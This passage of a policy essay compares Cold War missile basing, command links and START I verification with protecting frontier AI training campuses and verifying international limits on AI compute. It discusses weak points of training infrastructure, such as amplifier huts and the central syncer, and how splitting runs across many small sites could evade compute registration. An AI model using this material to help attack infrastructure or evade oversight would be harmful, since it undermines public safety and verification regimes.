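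The aircraft were safe only until their fuel ran low. If the Soviet Union had destroyed the airfields, the president would have had to use the missiles within five to six hours or lose them. Extra airfields were a poor solution. Covering the continental United States with airfields 25 miles apart would have taken 4,600 of them, and one chapter of OTA's report puts their cost at up to $40 billion, more than the report's summary does. The Soviet Union might also have used a feint to make the aircraft take off, then attacked them when they had to land. Because the missiles could be launched only in flight, a takeoff on a false alarm might have looked like preparation for an American attack.

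### Launching before the warheads land

Launch under attack is the most extreme form of reliance on warning, because the missiles escape by being fired. In OTA's examples, satellites would detect the hot exhaust of Soviet missiles almost at once and count them. After about five minutes, the satellites could show roughly which part of the country was under attack. After 15 minutes, radars and aircraft could predict which silo fields the warheads would hit. The president would give the order at about 20 minutes, and the first warheads would land at about 30.

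The Soviet Union could also aim at the president. A missile from a nearby submarine could reach Washington in five to ten minutes, before the warning sensors had detected the full attack. OTA saw three ways to handle this. The government could accept that the U.S. missile launch would fail and rely on submarines and bombers to retaliate. The president could choose responses in advance, which officers in airborne command posts would carry out unless he intervened. Or those officers could decide for themselves how to respond.

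Each solution gives up either the missiles or some of the president's control. A mistaken launch would also be irreversible unless engineers built in a way to disarm the missiles in flight, a suggestion OTA mentions. In 1956, RAND was willing to send bombers up on doubtful evidence but not to fire ICBMs, because firing them would mean "the cost of World War III."

### Sending the model away

A training campus cannot be flown to another base on warning, as bombers can. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. But a developer can send the weights, code and data to another site and continue the work there if that site has free chips.

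Operators could copy a checkpoint to another site before some weapons arrive, but not before others. The 20-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example takes 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit line. To travel 1,000 kilometers, a drone takes more than five hours, a cruise missile about an hour, and a ballistic missile about ten minutes. But radar may detect low-flying weapons only shortly before they arrive.

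A developer can avoid the race by sending a checkpoint every hour, which would use less than half the capacity of that line. An attack would then destroy at most about an hour and a half of work. Storing the copy would cost about $400 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte. Constant protection for bombers cost at least twice as much as alert, but for model weights it costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to wait for a warning. The training data may be larger, and a petabyte would take 22 hours to send, but the data changes slowly, so a developer can copy it once in advance.

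Warning is still useful for getting people out of the building, saving the latest work and preparing another site. RAND's graded responses suit these steps because a false alarm at a data center does little harm. The developer can delete an unneeded copy, and a short pause loses only computing time.

### Ukraine's data in 2022

The best-known evacuation of this kind took place in Ukraine. Before 2022, Ukrainian law required most government data and some private data to stay on servers in the country. Parliament lifted the restriction a week before Russia invaded, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*.

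On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services met Ukraine's ambassador in London for lunch. They listed the most important records on paper, including the population register and land ownership, tax payment and bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Amazon flew rugged, suitcase-sized storage units called Snowballs, which can each hold 80 terabytes, from Dublin to Poland, and Ukrainians took them over the border. Maxwell told The Stack that the first three reached Ukraine within about 48 hours of the lunch.

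By December 2022, Amazon had helped move 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data from 27 ministries, 18 universities and dozens of companies. Amazon put the cost of its whole Ukrainian effort, including relief supplies, at about $75 million. Its Snowball Edge storage units were useful because the war had strained Ukraine's networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon saved over 10PB of vital Ukrainian data using Snowball Edge SSDs*. Sending 10 petabytes over a 10-gigabit line would take three months without interruption. Much of the data eventually left over secure networks.

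Ukraine had plenty of warning, and Maxwell had seen by January that an attack was coming. But permission to move data came late, and the copying began only after the invasion. The evacuation succeeded partly because Kyiv did not fall and the servers kept working long enough for their data to be copied. If the first missiles had destroyed the servers, a law passed one week earlier would not have helped much. A government that wants to move its data out in a crisis therefore has to settle the legal questions well beforehand.

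Maxwell said at the time that "you can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile." This is true of data that a company has copied to several countries, but not of a single cloud region, as AWS's customers in Bahrain learned in 2026.

### The chips stay behind

Ukraine moved records and ordinary software, which can run on whatever servers a cloud company has free. According to AWS, PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, considered and rejected both moving its own hardware and switching off its services. An AI developer has a harder problem, because a copied checkpoint needs another cluster of similar size, just as a bomber that escapes an attack needs fuel and bombs.

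A 2026 War on the Rocks article argues that governments should rely on cloud systems that can shift work between regions, and notes that companies did this during the Gulf strikes. Its author discloses working for Microsoft, which sells such systems. The argument is convincing for ordinary government work, but for frontier training it assumes that someone will pay for reserve computing capacity.

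Suppose two-thirds of the $30 billion price of a gigawatt campus pays for chips and servers that lose their value in five years, and the rest for buildings, power and cooling that last 20. Owning the campus then costs $4.5 billion a year before electricity. A developer could hold it in reserve in several ways:

| Use of the reserve campus | Yearly cost | Effect of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | $4.5 billion | None on other work |
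| Rented out at a 30% discount, with the right to take it back | $1.35 billion | Tenants lose their machines at short notice |
| Running the developer's own experiments | Almost nothing | The experiments stop |

Cloud companies already rent out computing that they can take back, and AWS gives customers two minutes' notice. Using the reserve for experiments is cheapest, but it works only for a developer that already owns two campuses of similar size. If the second campus serves paying customers, moving the training run there means cutting them off.

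By comparison, OTA's ground-alert fleet would have cost about $3 billion a year in 1980 dollars, or roughly $12 billion today. An idle gigawatt is cheaper but worse value, because idle chips produce nothing, whereas a bomber on alert deterred an attack while it waited. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while the Air Force still flies B-52s built in the early 1960s.

The reserve would also have to last much longer than an escaped aircraft needs to. Even if the developer rebuilt its campus at the fastest target pace, the reserve would have to carry the training run for about 12 months, with no backup if an enemy struck again.

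Several developers could share one reserve to cut costs. Five companies sharing one idle gigawatt would each pay $0.9 billion a year. This works if an attacker hits one company, but a campaign like Ukraine's strikes on Yandex could disable several campuses in a week, and the companies would then compete for the same reserve chips.

Governments can create a reserve by decree, as Putin did when he ordered Russian data centers to set aside 10% of their capacity. Ten percent of the IT power at the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers would be about 1.6 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2 has. But that power would be split among 99 sites, averaging 16 megawatts each, many with different owners and chips. A large training run could use it only if the sites could work together over long distances.

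## Command links and links between training sites

Ninety-nine data centers could share one training run only if data moved between them quickly enough. Dispersed missiles also depended on communication links. Spreading them over thousands of shelters made them harder to destroy, but each one still needed a launch order from the president, and the network carrying that order was a target.

### What a missile in a shelter had to send and receive

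OTA wrote that the MX force had to receive, at a minimum, an Emergency Action Message, a short coded order to carry out a preplanned strike. Twenty bits can encode more than a million different orders in one format. Even a 300-bit-per-second teletype link could deliver 20 bits in less than a tenth of a second.

Commanders also wanted status reports in peacetime and confirmation of each launch. If they chose a target outside the prepared plans, they would have to send its coordinates, the warhead's angle of descent, and settings for timing and fuzing. After an attack, they would need to know which missiles had survived.

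In Carter's shelter plan, fiber-optic cable would have linked every shelter to an operations center and to other shelters in peacetime, at 48,000 bits per second. Because an eavesdropper might have learned from the traffic which shelters held missiles, missiles and decoys would both have sent encrypted reports in the same format. *Cable Data Network for the MX-Missile System* (Balicki, 1982) describes how engineers at GTE chose a layout for this network. Only four designs met every requirement, and the engineers compared them partly on how well they kept the missiles' locations uncertain.

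### Which links would fail first

The cable network would probably have failed first. Nuclear explosions could destroy cables and switching stations. One explosion high above the atmosphere could also create a sudden electric field of up to 50,000 volts per meter over large parts of the United States, enough to damage all kinds of electronics. OTA thought landlines might be useful only before an attack.

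Commanders would then have relied on aircraft. The Air Force planned to keep one airborne launch control center in the air at all times and another ready on a runway. Its crew would relay orders from the president's emergency command post, a converted Boeing 747. Each radio link had its own weakness:

| Link | Use after an attack | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency radio | Orders between aircraft and to shelters | High-altitude explosions could black it out for hours |
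| Ultrahigh-frequency satellite radio | Orders between the command aircraft | Jamming, or blackouts of a few hours over some regions |
| Ultrahigh-frequency radio between aircraft | Orders across the country | A chain of aircraft would take time to form |
| Medium-frequency radio | Orders to shelters and reports from them | Short range |

Only the medium-frequency link, in the same band as AM radio stations, would have let the shelters reply. Each shelter's buried antenna would have radiated about 2 watts, so surviving shelters would have repeated one another's reports in unison to strengthen the signal. By then, only shelters with missiles would have been transmitting, so detecting a signal could have revealed where the missiles were. But the signal would have been too weak for distant ground stations and ships to pick up, and the upper atmosphere would have kept it from reaching satellites.

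The surviving missiles could also have divided up the targets themselves. Missile 1 would have held the most important set of targets, missile 2 the next, and so on to missile 200. After an attack, missile 200 would have listened for missile 1 and taken over its targets if it heard nothing. Missile 199 would have done the same for missile 2, and so on. If 89 of the 200 missiles survived, each set would have had about a 45% chance of keeping its own missile. With the backup, each of the 100 most important sets would have had about a 69% chance of being covered.

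The aircraft had to come within 50 to 100 miles of the shelters to receive their signals, and might have flown through dust and radiation to get that close. It would have had to land after about 14 hours, and the Soviet Union might have destroyed every airfield that close to the shelters. OTA suggested fixing this by putting a satellite terminal at every shelter, for about $500 million, or just over 1% of the cost of the shelter system. New satellites could have orbited about halfway to the Moon, and a Soviet missile would have taken about 18 hours to reach them.

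### Fewer control centers than missiles

The Minuteman force already had a weak point of this kind. Each squadron had 50 silos and five launch control centers, which were underground capsules staffed by two officers. Buried cable connected them, so any center could monitor and command any silo in its squadron. The 1,000 missiles therefore depended on 100 centers. An attacker sending two warheads at each target would have needed 2,000 for the silos but only 200 for the centers. The US Department of Defense had seen this danger in the Soviet SS-9 missile.

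The Air Force again turned to aircraft. From 1967, airborne crews could send launch commands by radio directly to the silos if the underground centers were destroyed. Strategic Air Command also kept a command aircraft called Looking Glass in the air continuously from 1961 to 1990. An attacker could not target it in advance as it could a buried capsule, but without the underground centers, the president's link to a thousand missiles would depend on a handful of aircraft with limited fuel.

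Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts had spent too much effort counting weapons and too little on the system that directed them. He concluded that the command system was so vulnerable that the United States could not retaliate effectively, and that this weakness invited a Soviet first strike. In a review of the book, *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, Grier wrote that perhaps as few as 250 warheads could destroy American nuclear command and control. That is an eighth of what an attack on the Minuteman silos would have taken.

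The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) credits Paul Bracken's 1983 book with an early and credible account of the same problem. In 1987, Ashton Carter, who had worked on OTA's MX study, sorted American command centers, communication nodes and warning sensors into three categories of likely Soviet targets, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is there a ghost in the machine* (2018).

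Blair's conclusion seems to conflict with OTA's finding that acceptable technical solutions existed for every basing mode, largely because OTA described systems the government could buy, while Blair examined the one it had. Even so, a 250-warhead attack on the command system would not have guaranteed the Soviet Union's safety. It could not have known whether a surviving officer could still give an order, or what submarine crews would do if they heard nothing. Such an attack might also have killed the only people able to end the war.

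Blair wanted improvements that would let the United States retaliate promptly even after a first strike. In the long term, he wanted a system that could wait at least 24 hours before retaliating. OTA's aircraft, with 14 hours of endurance, could not have supported that alone. The problem has continued since the Cold War. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* still refers to the "acute vulnerability" of American nuclear command and communications, and cites it as one reason launch procedures are designed for speed.

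### What linked training sites exchange

In ordinary synchronized training, every site starts each step with an identical copy of the model. Each site processes different data and calculates a gradient, which is a list of how every number in the model should change to reduce its errors. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and apply the result, so the copies match again before the next step. If one part is slow, the other chips sit idle, as Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

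Suppose a model has one trillion values and each takes one byte to send. One exchange is then 8 trillion bits, about 400 billion times as long as a 20-bit launch order. It takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 8 seconds at 1 terabit per second. If a training step takes 5 seconds of computing, exchanging all the values after every step over the slower link would leave the chips idle 94% of the time.

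Low-communication training reduces the waiting by letting the sites work alone for a while. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and ends with its own weights, θₘ.
3. Each site calculates its change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
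4. The sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, where M is the number of sites.
5. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update θ, carrying over some momentum from earlier updates.
6. Every site starts again from the new θ.

Later versions also split the model into pieces and send one piece at a time while the chips keep working. With 24 pieces, each site sends about 333 billion bits per step, which takes 3.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and fits inside a 5-second step. The table shows how much of the time the chips would spend computing in this example:

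| Method | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange everything after every step | 6% | 38% |
| Exchange everything after every 24 steps | 60% | 94% |
| Send one of 24 pieces during every step | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further by letting sites train without keeping pace with one another. Each group of chips, called a learner, could be a whole site. A central program, the syncer, collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. If a learner is missing, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and continues.

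The syncer still has to wait briefly for slower learners. In a test with eight learners of different speeds, waiting for all of them kept the chips doing useful work only 84% of the time. Accepting updates from as few as one learner raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late updates brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of computing time.

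In another test, rounding the updates from 16 bits per value to 4 also cut the traffic with almost no harm to the model, but rounding to 2 bits raised the model's error by 32%.

### What has worked across real distances

Microsoft has announced the largest link between training sites. In November 2025 it said it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at a single facility. The company added 120,000 miles of fiber for its dedicated network in a year by laying new cable and reusing fiber it already owned. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable, so that total does not show how many separate routes exist.

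Distance itself is a minor obstacle, since light crosses 700 miles of fiber in about 6 milliseconds, far less time than a training step takes. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* nevertheless identifies this delay as the main remaining variable to manage, because synchronized training exchanges many messages in each step. Microsoft's announcement gives no speed for the link and names no model that the two campuses trained together. It is evidence that Microsoft considered the link worth building, but it does not establish how well a shared run performs.

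Google reports in a company post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In simulations with eight data centers, its method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training.

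A trillion-parameter model is 83 times as large and, with the same method and step time, would need roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second. An ordinary leased connection can't carry that much, but a company with its own fiber easily can, since a single strand can carry many terabits per second.

The published experiments are easier to check but further from frontier scale. The Google paper tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, on thousands of chips at most. It also simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips would do useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later. Models trained under this pattern of failures scored about as well as conventional ones. But the failures were random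 and hit small groups of chips, whereas an attacker would choose its targets and might disable several sites and the syncer together.

More sites also made the results slightly worse. With 16 learners and no failures, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 33.6 on image tasks, compared with 38.2 for conventional training. The researchers expect larger models and more training data to close the gap, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which low-communication methods improved with model size and sometimes beat conventional training. The 16-site plan priced earlier assumed that sites could share a training run without losing efficiency. That looks plausible for 16 sites but is untested for 680 small ones.

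Other groups have had mixed results. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for models of more than 100 billion parameters and claims the largest model yet trained on a decentralized cluster. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most research has compared how well models predict text and has largely not explored their later performance on practical tasks. Google's researchers say that this group's variant did worse than conventional training, which they attribute to its weaker initial training. Google's models did as well as conventional ones on most later tests and better on arithmetic, but worse on a demanding knowledge test, 18.6 against 21.4.

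### Where the links could break

Cables from different companies often lie in the same trench, beside a railway or highway, because one right of way is cheaper than two. A developer that leases two lines in case one fails may find that both cross the same bridge, so one excavator can cut both.

Light also fades as it travels, so operators amplify it about every 80 to 100 kilometers in small buildings along the route. A link between Microsoft's two campuses would need 11 to 14 of these huts. Their locations are known, they often have little more than a fence around them, and they need electricity. On December 25, 2020, a bomb outside an AT&T building in Nashville cut the building's power. When the backup batteries ran out, phone and internet customers in several states lost service, some for days.

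Cable repairs on land are usually quick. In April 2022, saboteurs cut long-distance fiber cables at several places around Paris in one night, and operators restored most service within about a day. Undersea repairs take longer because a ship has to reach the damage. Two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other in November 2024, and both were working again in less than two weeks. Three cables damaged in the Red Sea in early 2024 took months to repair, partly because ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. When more Red Sea cables failed in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of delays. Longer routes would barely slow low-communication training if they had enough capacity.

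That capacity may not be available. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) deals with training that shares machines and networks with customer services. A large exchange of training updates can slow those services down. After a cable cut, training and customer services would compete for the remaining links.

The syncer is the nearest equivalent of a launch control center, since destroying it would stop the exchange without damaging any AI chips. But it is much easier to replace. Google's version does simple arithmetic on ordinary processors, so a developer can keep a spare at another site with a recent copy of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces the dependence on a full exchange by letting sites mix their updates with only some of the others at a time. The method degrades gradually when links fail, but the paper tested it only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

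Software faults are harder to contain, because every site usually runs the same code. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and took its services offline for about six hours, although no buildings were damaged. In a training run, if one site sends corrupted updates, the syncer may average them into the shared model and spread the damage to every site. Developers can reject updates that look abnormal and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Google's system also records the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly, which should help them find where an error began. These measures don't stop an intruder who controls the software at all the sites.

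### A missed order and a missed update

A missile force most needs its communication links during the half hour in which an enemy attacks, which is also when the enemy is trying hardest to cut them. Launch orders are so short that designers could use slow, robust radios, and OTA's solution was to provide several kinds so that no single effect would disable them all.

A link between training sites needs far more capacity than a command link, but it can tolerate short outages. If it fails for a few minutes, a site can keep training and merge its work later. In a longer outage, the sites' copies of the model drift apart, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* warns that skipping synchronizations risks making the training unstable. At 5 seconds per step, a site isolated for a day would take more than 17,000 steps, while Google's tests synchronized every piece of the model within 24 steps. The developer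 would probably discard that day's work and give the site a fresh copy of the model.

A site can rejoin quickly. It needs the current model and the optimizer's working records, which together are about three times the size of the model. For a model with a trillion one-byte values, the transfer takes four minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Google's design lets the other sites continue for up to 24 steps during the transfer, or two minutes in this example, so they might have to pause for the remaining two.

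The loss therefore depends on how many sites share the run. Cutting off one of 16 equal sites for a day loses a sixteenth of a day's training. With only two equal sites, it loses half a day's training, because the developer can keep only one of the two diverging copies of the model. In either case, the isolated site can use its chips to run experiments or serve customers until the cable works again.

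If the chips at a gigawatt campus cannot be given other work, each idle day costs about $12 million, based on the earlier estimate of $4.5 billion a year. A second 700-mile fiber route, at an assumed $100,000 per mile, would cost $70 million, or about as much as six idle days. It would be a much cheaper safeguard than a spare campus, as long as the two routes did not share a trench, a hut or a control system.

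## Staying countable while hard to hit

Hiding a weapon from an attacker also hides it from a treaty partner. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms agreements from outside, using satellites, radar and electronic listening posts. The treaties called these methods national technical means of verification. Silos were easy to count this way because they take a long time to build and satellites can photograph the work. A missile that might be in any of 23 shelters was much harder to count.

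*Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of OTA's 1981 study, explains that each side would fear the other could add missiles to a shelter system in secret, or keep them in storage and deploy them all at once, which is called breakout. The system would already have the roads, crews and command links that the extra missiles needed. If the Soviet Union copied Carter's plan and hid a second ten-warhead missile in each of its 200 clusters, it would gain 2,000 warheads without building any new shelters.

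Missile ships posed the same problem. American and Soviet negotiators found no way to count them that also left them hard to find, so SALT II banned them. A distinctive design would make the ships easier to count but also easier to follow. Confining them to known areas of ocean would narrow an enemy's search.

### Opening the shelters to satellites

The Air Force planned to solve this by making the number of missiles public and keeping their locations secret. Each cluster of 23 shelters would get one missile. Workers would assemble the missile and its launcher at a separate site, where satellites could easily photograph them. A special vehicle would then carry them to the cluster along a road built for that purpose, and crews would close the cluster's entrance with a barrier. Anyone bringing in a second missile would have to remove the barrier, which would leave clear traces.

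The Air Force also planned two view ports in the roof of every shelter, or 9,200 in all. At least once a year, crews would dig away the five feet of earth above each port and lift off the cover so that satellites could see inside. The photographs might reveal which shelter held the missile, but the crews could then move it.

GAO concluded in 1981 that the open assembly and the controlled route should prevent anyone from adding missiles undetected. It said the view ports "appear unnecessary" and recommended that the Defense Department reconsider them. The Air Force estimated that the barriers, ports and other extra features would cost about $1 billion. The Defense Department had already cut the ports per shelter from four to two, and Congress had also questioned whether the shelters needed them.

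The department wanted the features partly to set a precedent for any future Soviet mobile missile. GAO's reasoning fits the American side, where Congress funded the missiles publicly. The ports would have been more useful in a Soviet copy of the system, because they could have exposed a missile that had never passed through the assembly site.

### What SALT II allowed

The United States had once opposed mobile missiles. In 1972 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Soviet delegation that Washington would see their deployment as inconsistent with the aims of the first SALT agreement. He was thinking of the SS-16, a Soviet missile that a truck could carry. SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, barred the SS-16, and a protocol banned deploying any mobile ICBM launchers until the end of 1981. The protocol would have expired well before the first MX was ready in 1986.

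SALT II also banned new fixed launchers, and the two governments disagreed about whether a shelter was one. Soviet officials said it was, which would have made the MX plan a huge violation. American officials replied that a shelter could not fire a missile without the mobile launcher, which carried the power supply and communications equipment. The redesign of April 1980 slightly weakened this argument, because the launcher would need the shelter's physical support to fire.

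Because SALT II did not limit stored missiles, each side also worried that the other would reload its launchers. The treaty banned systems for rapid reloading, but in vague terms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described an exercise in which Soviet crews practiced reloading 25 to 40 SS-18 silos. It reported that most American analysts thought the exercise violated the intent of SALT II, though perhaps not its wording.

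The negotiators had a better method for aircraft. They required planes that carried certain weapons to have "functionally related observable differences" from similar planes that did not. These were features that a satellite could see and that affected what the plane could do, so a coat of paint would not count.

### How START I counted mobile missiles

By 1991 the Soviet Union's truck-mounted SS-25s and rail-based SS-24s carried about 660 warheads in all. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed that year, capped each side at 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. It combined national technical means with on-site checks, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes in detail. The main rules were:

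| Rule | How it worked | Cheating it made harder |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bases | Truck launchers lived in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each | Keeping launchers at secret bases |
| Factory monitoring | Inspectors stayed at the gates of the assembly plant and counted missiles as they left | Building uncounted missiles |
| Serial numbers | Each mobile missile had a unique number, which inspectors could check | Replacing a counted missile with a hidden one |
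| Notice of moves | At least 24 hours before a launcher left for another base, and within 48 hours of its arrival | Moving missiles in or out of the force unnoticed |
| Notice of exercises | Within 18 hours of the start and 8 hours of the end, with a right to inspect the returning missiles | Bringing extra missiles back to base |
| Display on request | Crews opened the garage roofs and left the launchers in view of satellites | Hiding extra launchers in garages |
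| Limits on spares | At most 250 stored missiles and 110 spare launchers for mobile ICBMs | Breakout and reloading |

The sliding roofs that let Soviet crews fire from their garages also let American analysts count the launchers, much as the MX view ports would have let Soviet analysts count missiles. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* has standard forms for requesting a display of launchers. Each side could make seven requests a year.

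The Defense Threat Reduction Agency kept up to 30 American monitors at Votkinsk, where workers assembled the SS-25, and they recorded the serial number on every missile that left. Russia had the same right at the MX plant in Utah until April 2001, a year after the United States announced that it had ended production.

In peacetime the treaty made truck-mounted missiles about as easy to attack as missiles in silos, because each restricted area covered only two square miles and one half-megaton warhead could destroy ordinary trucks over about 30. In a crisis, the launchers could spread over a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers (48,000 square miles), which would take about 1,600 warheads to cover. The treaty also let a country stop sending notices during such a dispersal. The launchers could therefore be counted in normal times and still hide in a crisis if the warning came early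 enough.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that the rules would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to hide some missiles, but would have made it harder and riskier. After 15 years of counting, the United States was far more certain of the number of Russian mobile missiles. Any missiles the Soviet Union had hidden before the treaty would have been aging without proper maintenance.

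START I expired on December 5, 2009, and the American monitors left Votkinsk. The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, left out the factory monitoring, the exercise notices and the inspections after exercises. It extended serial-number checks to every missile and heavy bomber it limited, and required 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory. In the first 11 months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out 33 inspections.

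American officials argued that they needed less monitoring because Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, while the Soviet Union had built dozens. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* argued that the treaty would let Russia keep reload missiles for each mobile launcher, and noted that earlier agreements had recognized that crews might reload one in under four hours.

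Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on February 21, 2023, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and the treaty's only permitted extension ran out on February 5, 2026. American satellites can still photograph Russian bases, but analysts can't read a missile's serial number from the images.

### Counting chips and checking their work

No treaty limits AI training, but several researchers have worked out how governments could check compliance with one. Some visibility would be necessary even without a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if rivals can see each other's AI projects well.

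Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the task into finding the chips and then showing that nobody is using them for a banned training run. Many of their methods resemble START I's. The last column gives the two authors' own estimates of readiness:

| Missile rule | Equivalent for computing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bases | A list of AI data centers, with inspectors to count chips and cameras to show that none leave | Inspectors could start at once if governments let them in |
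| Factory monitoring | Tracking chips from the plants that make them | Work must start well before a treaty |
| Serial numbers | Chips that report their own location | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| Visible differences tied to function | Limits on how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips | Minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Warhead inspections | Inferring the type of work from power use and network traffic | Under two years, but uncertain against a government that cheats |
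| Barriers and seals | A tamper-proof processor that records what each chip does | One to three years on existing servers, two to five for new chips |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges more than 20 verification mechanisms into six layers, each with a mechanism for every part of the task. It concludes that most of the methods it studied need years of research, and it lists open research problems. Governments could make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as letting inspectors read a developer's code.

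A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server whose position is known. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers. Someone who extracts that key can have a computer near the server answer for a chip on another continent.

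Showing what the chips did requires very complete records. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips, which can perform 72 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. If inspectors verify 95% of it, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, so the unexplained work could hide a run five times the limit. Inspectors would need to verify about 99% of the work to rule out any run above the limit.

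### Training runs spread over small sites

Counting is harder if a developer spreads a run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide sites of that size, and that one determined to cheat would accept 30% higher training costs. They therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

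A developer could also rent computing from several cloud companies and keep each order below the size the companies must report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly notes that power monitoring works best when a run draws a lot of power in one place.

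The 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues tried to close this gap by requiring registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested this rule in a simulation and found that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits using only unregistered sites. He proposes remedies that include registering clusters by memory as well as speed, tracking chips, examining financial records and encouraging whistleblowers. The simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and nobody is known to have trained a frontier model this way.

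Rahman agrees that frontier-scale data centers are too large to hide. Staying under the registration limit would be extremely difficult, since matching Colossus 2 would take about 92,000 sites of 16 H100-equivalents each. In his simulation, efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows.

More sites also mean more people who know about them. Suppose each site has ten staff, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling foreign inspectors. With 20 sites, the chance that nobody talks is 82%. Matching Colossus 2 would take 295 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents each, and the chance would fall to 5%. Employees on a secret government project might be less likely to talk.

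The strongest reason to expect detection is that advanced chips come from few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chips, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that export controls remain useful even if training spreads out. But a count of chips would have to be very accurate. Losing track of 1% of 300 mobile missiles would mean missing three. If the chips at the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers use power about as efficiently as those at the five largest, the 99 sites hold roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. Losing track of 1% of those would leave 170,000 unaccounted for, more than the whole 20-site cluster in Scher and Thiergart's example.

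Inspectors will therefore probably be able to find the largest training runs for some years, but not every run that exceeds a low limit. Developers who spread out to survive an attack need not hide from inspectors. The 16 sites of 77 megawatts priced earlier would each be large enough to find and declare. Spreading the computing over 680 sites of 1.5 megawatts would protect it from missiles in much the same way that a cheater would avoid inspection, so other governments would have more reason to distrust that plan.

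### Planning for inspection before construction

The MX and START I suggest that designers should decide how others will count a system before building it. The Air Force could design the MX road, launcher and shelters around controlled assembly from the start. START I negotiators had to find a way to count missiles that the Soviet Union had already built, and American estimates of their number were uncertain for years.

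For AI, the most urgent step is probably to build location checks and secure processors into new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace most of those already in use. A data center's owner could also provide separate power meters, places for cameras, and a few controlled entrances for equipment. Chip movements might be easier to inspect at an underground site, since every chip would have to pass through one of a few tunnels, much as missiles passed through the gates at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

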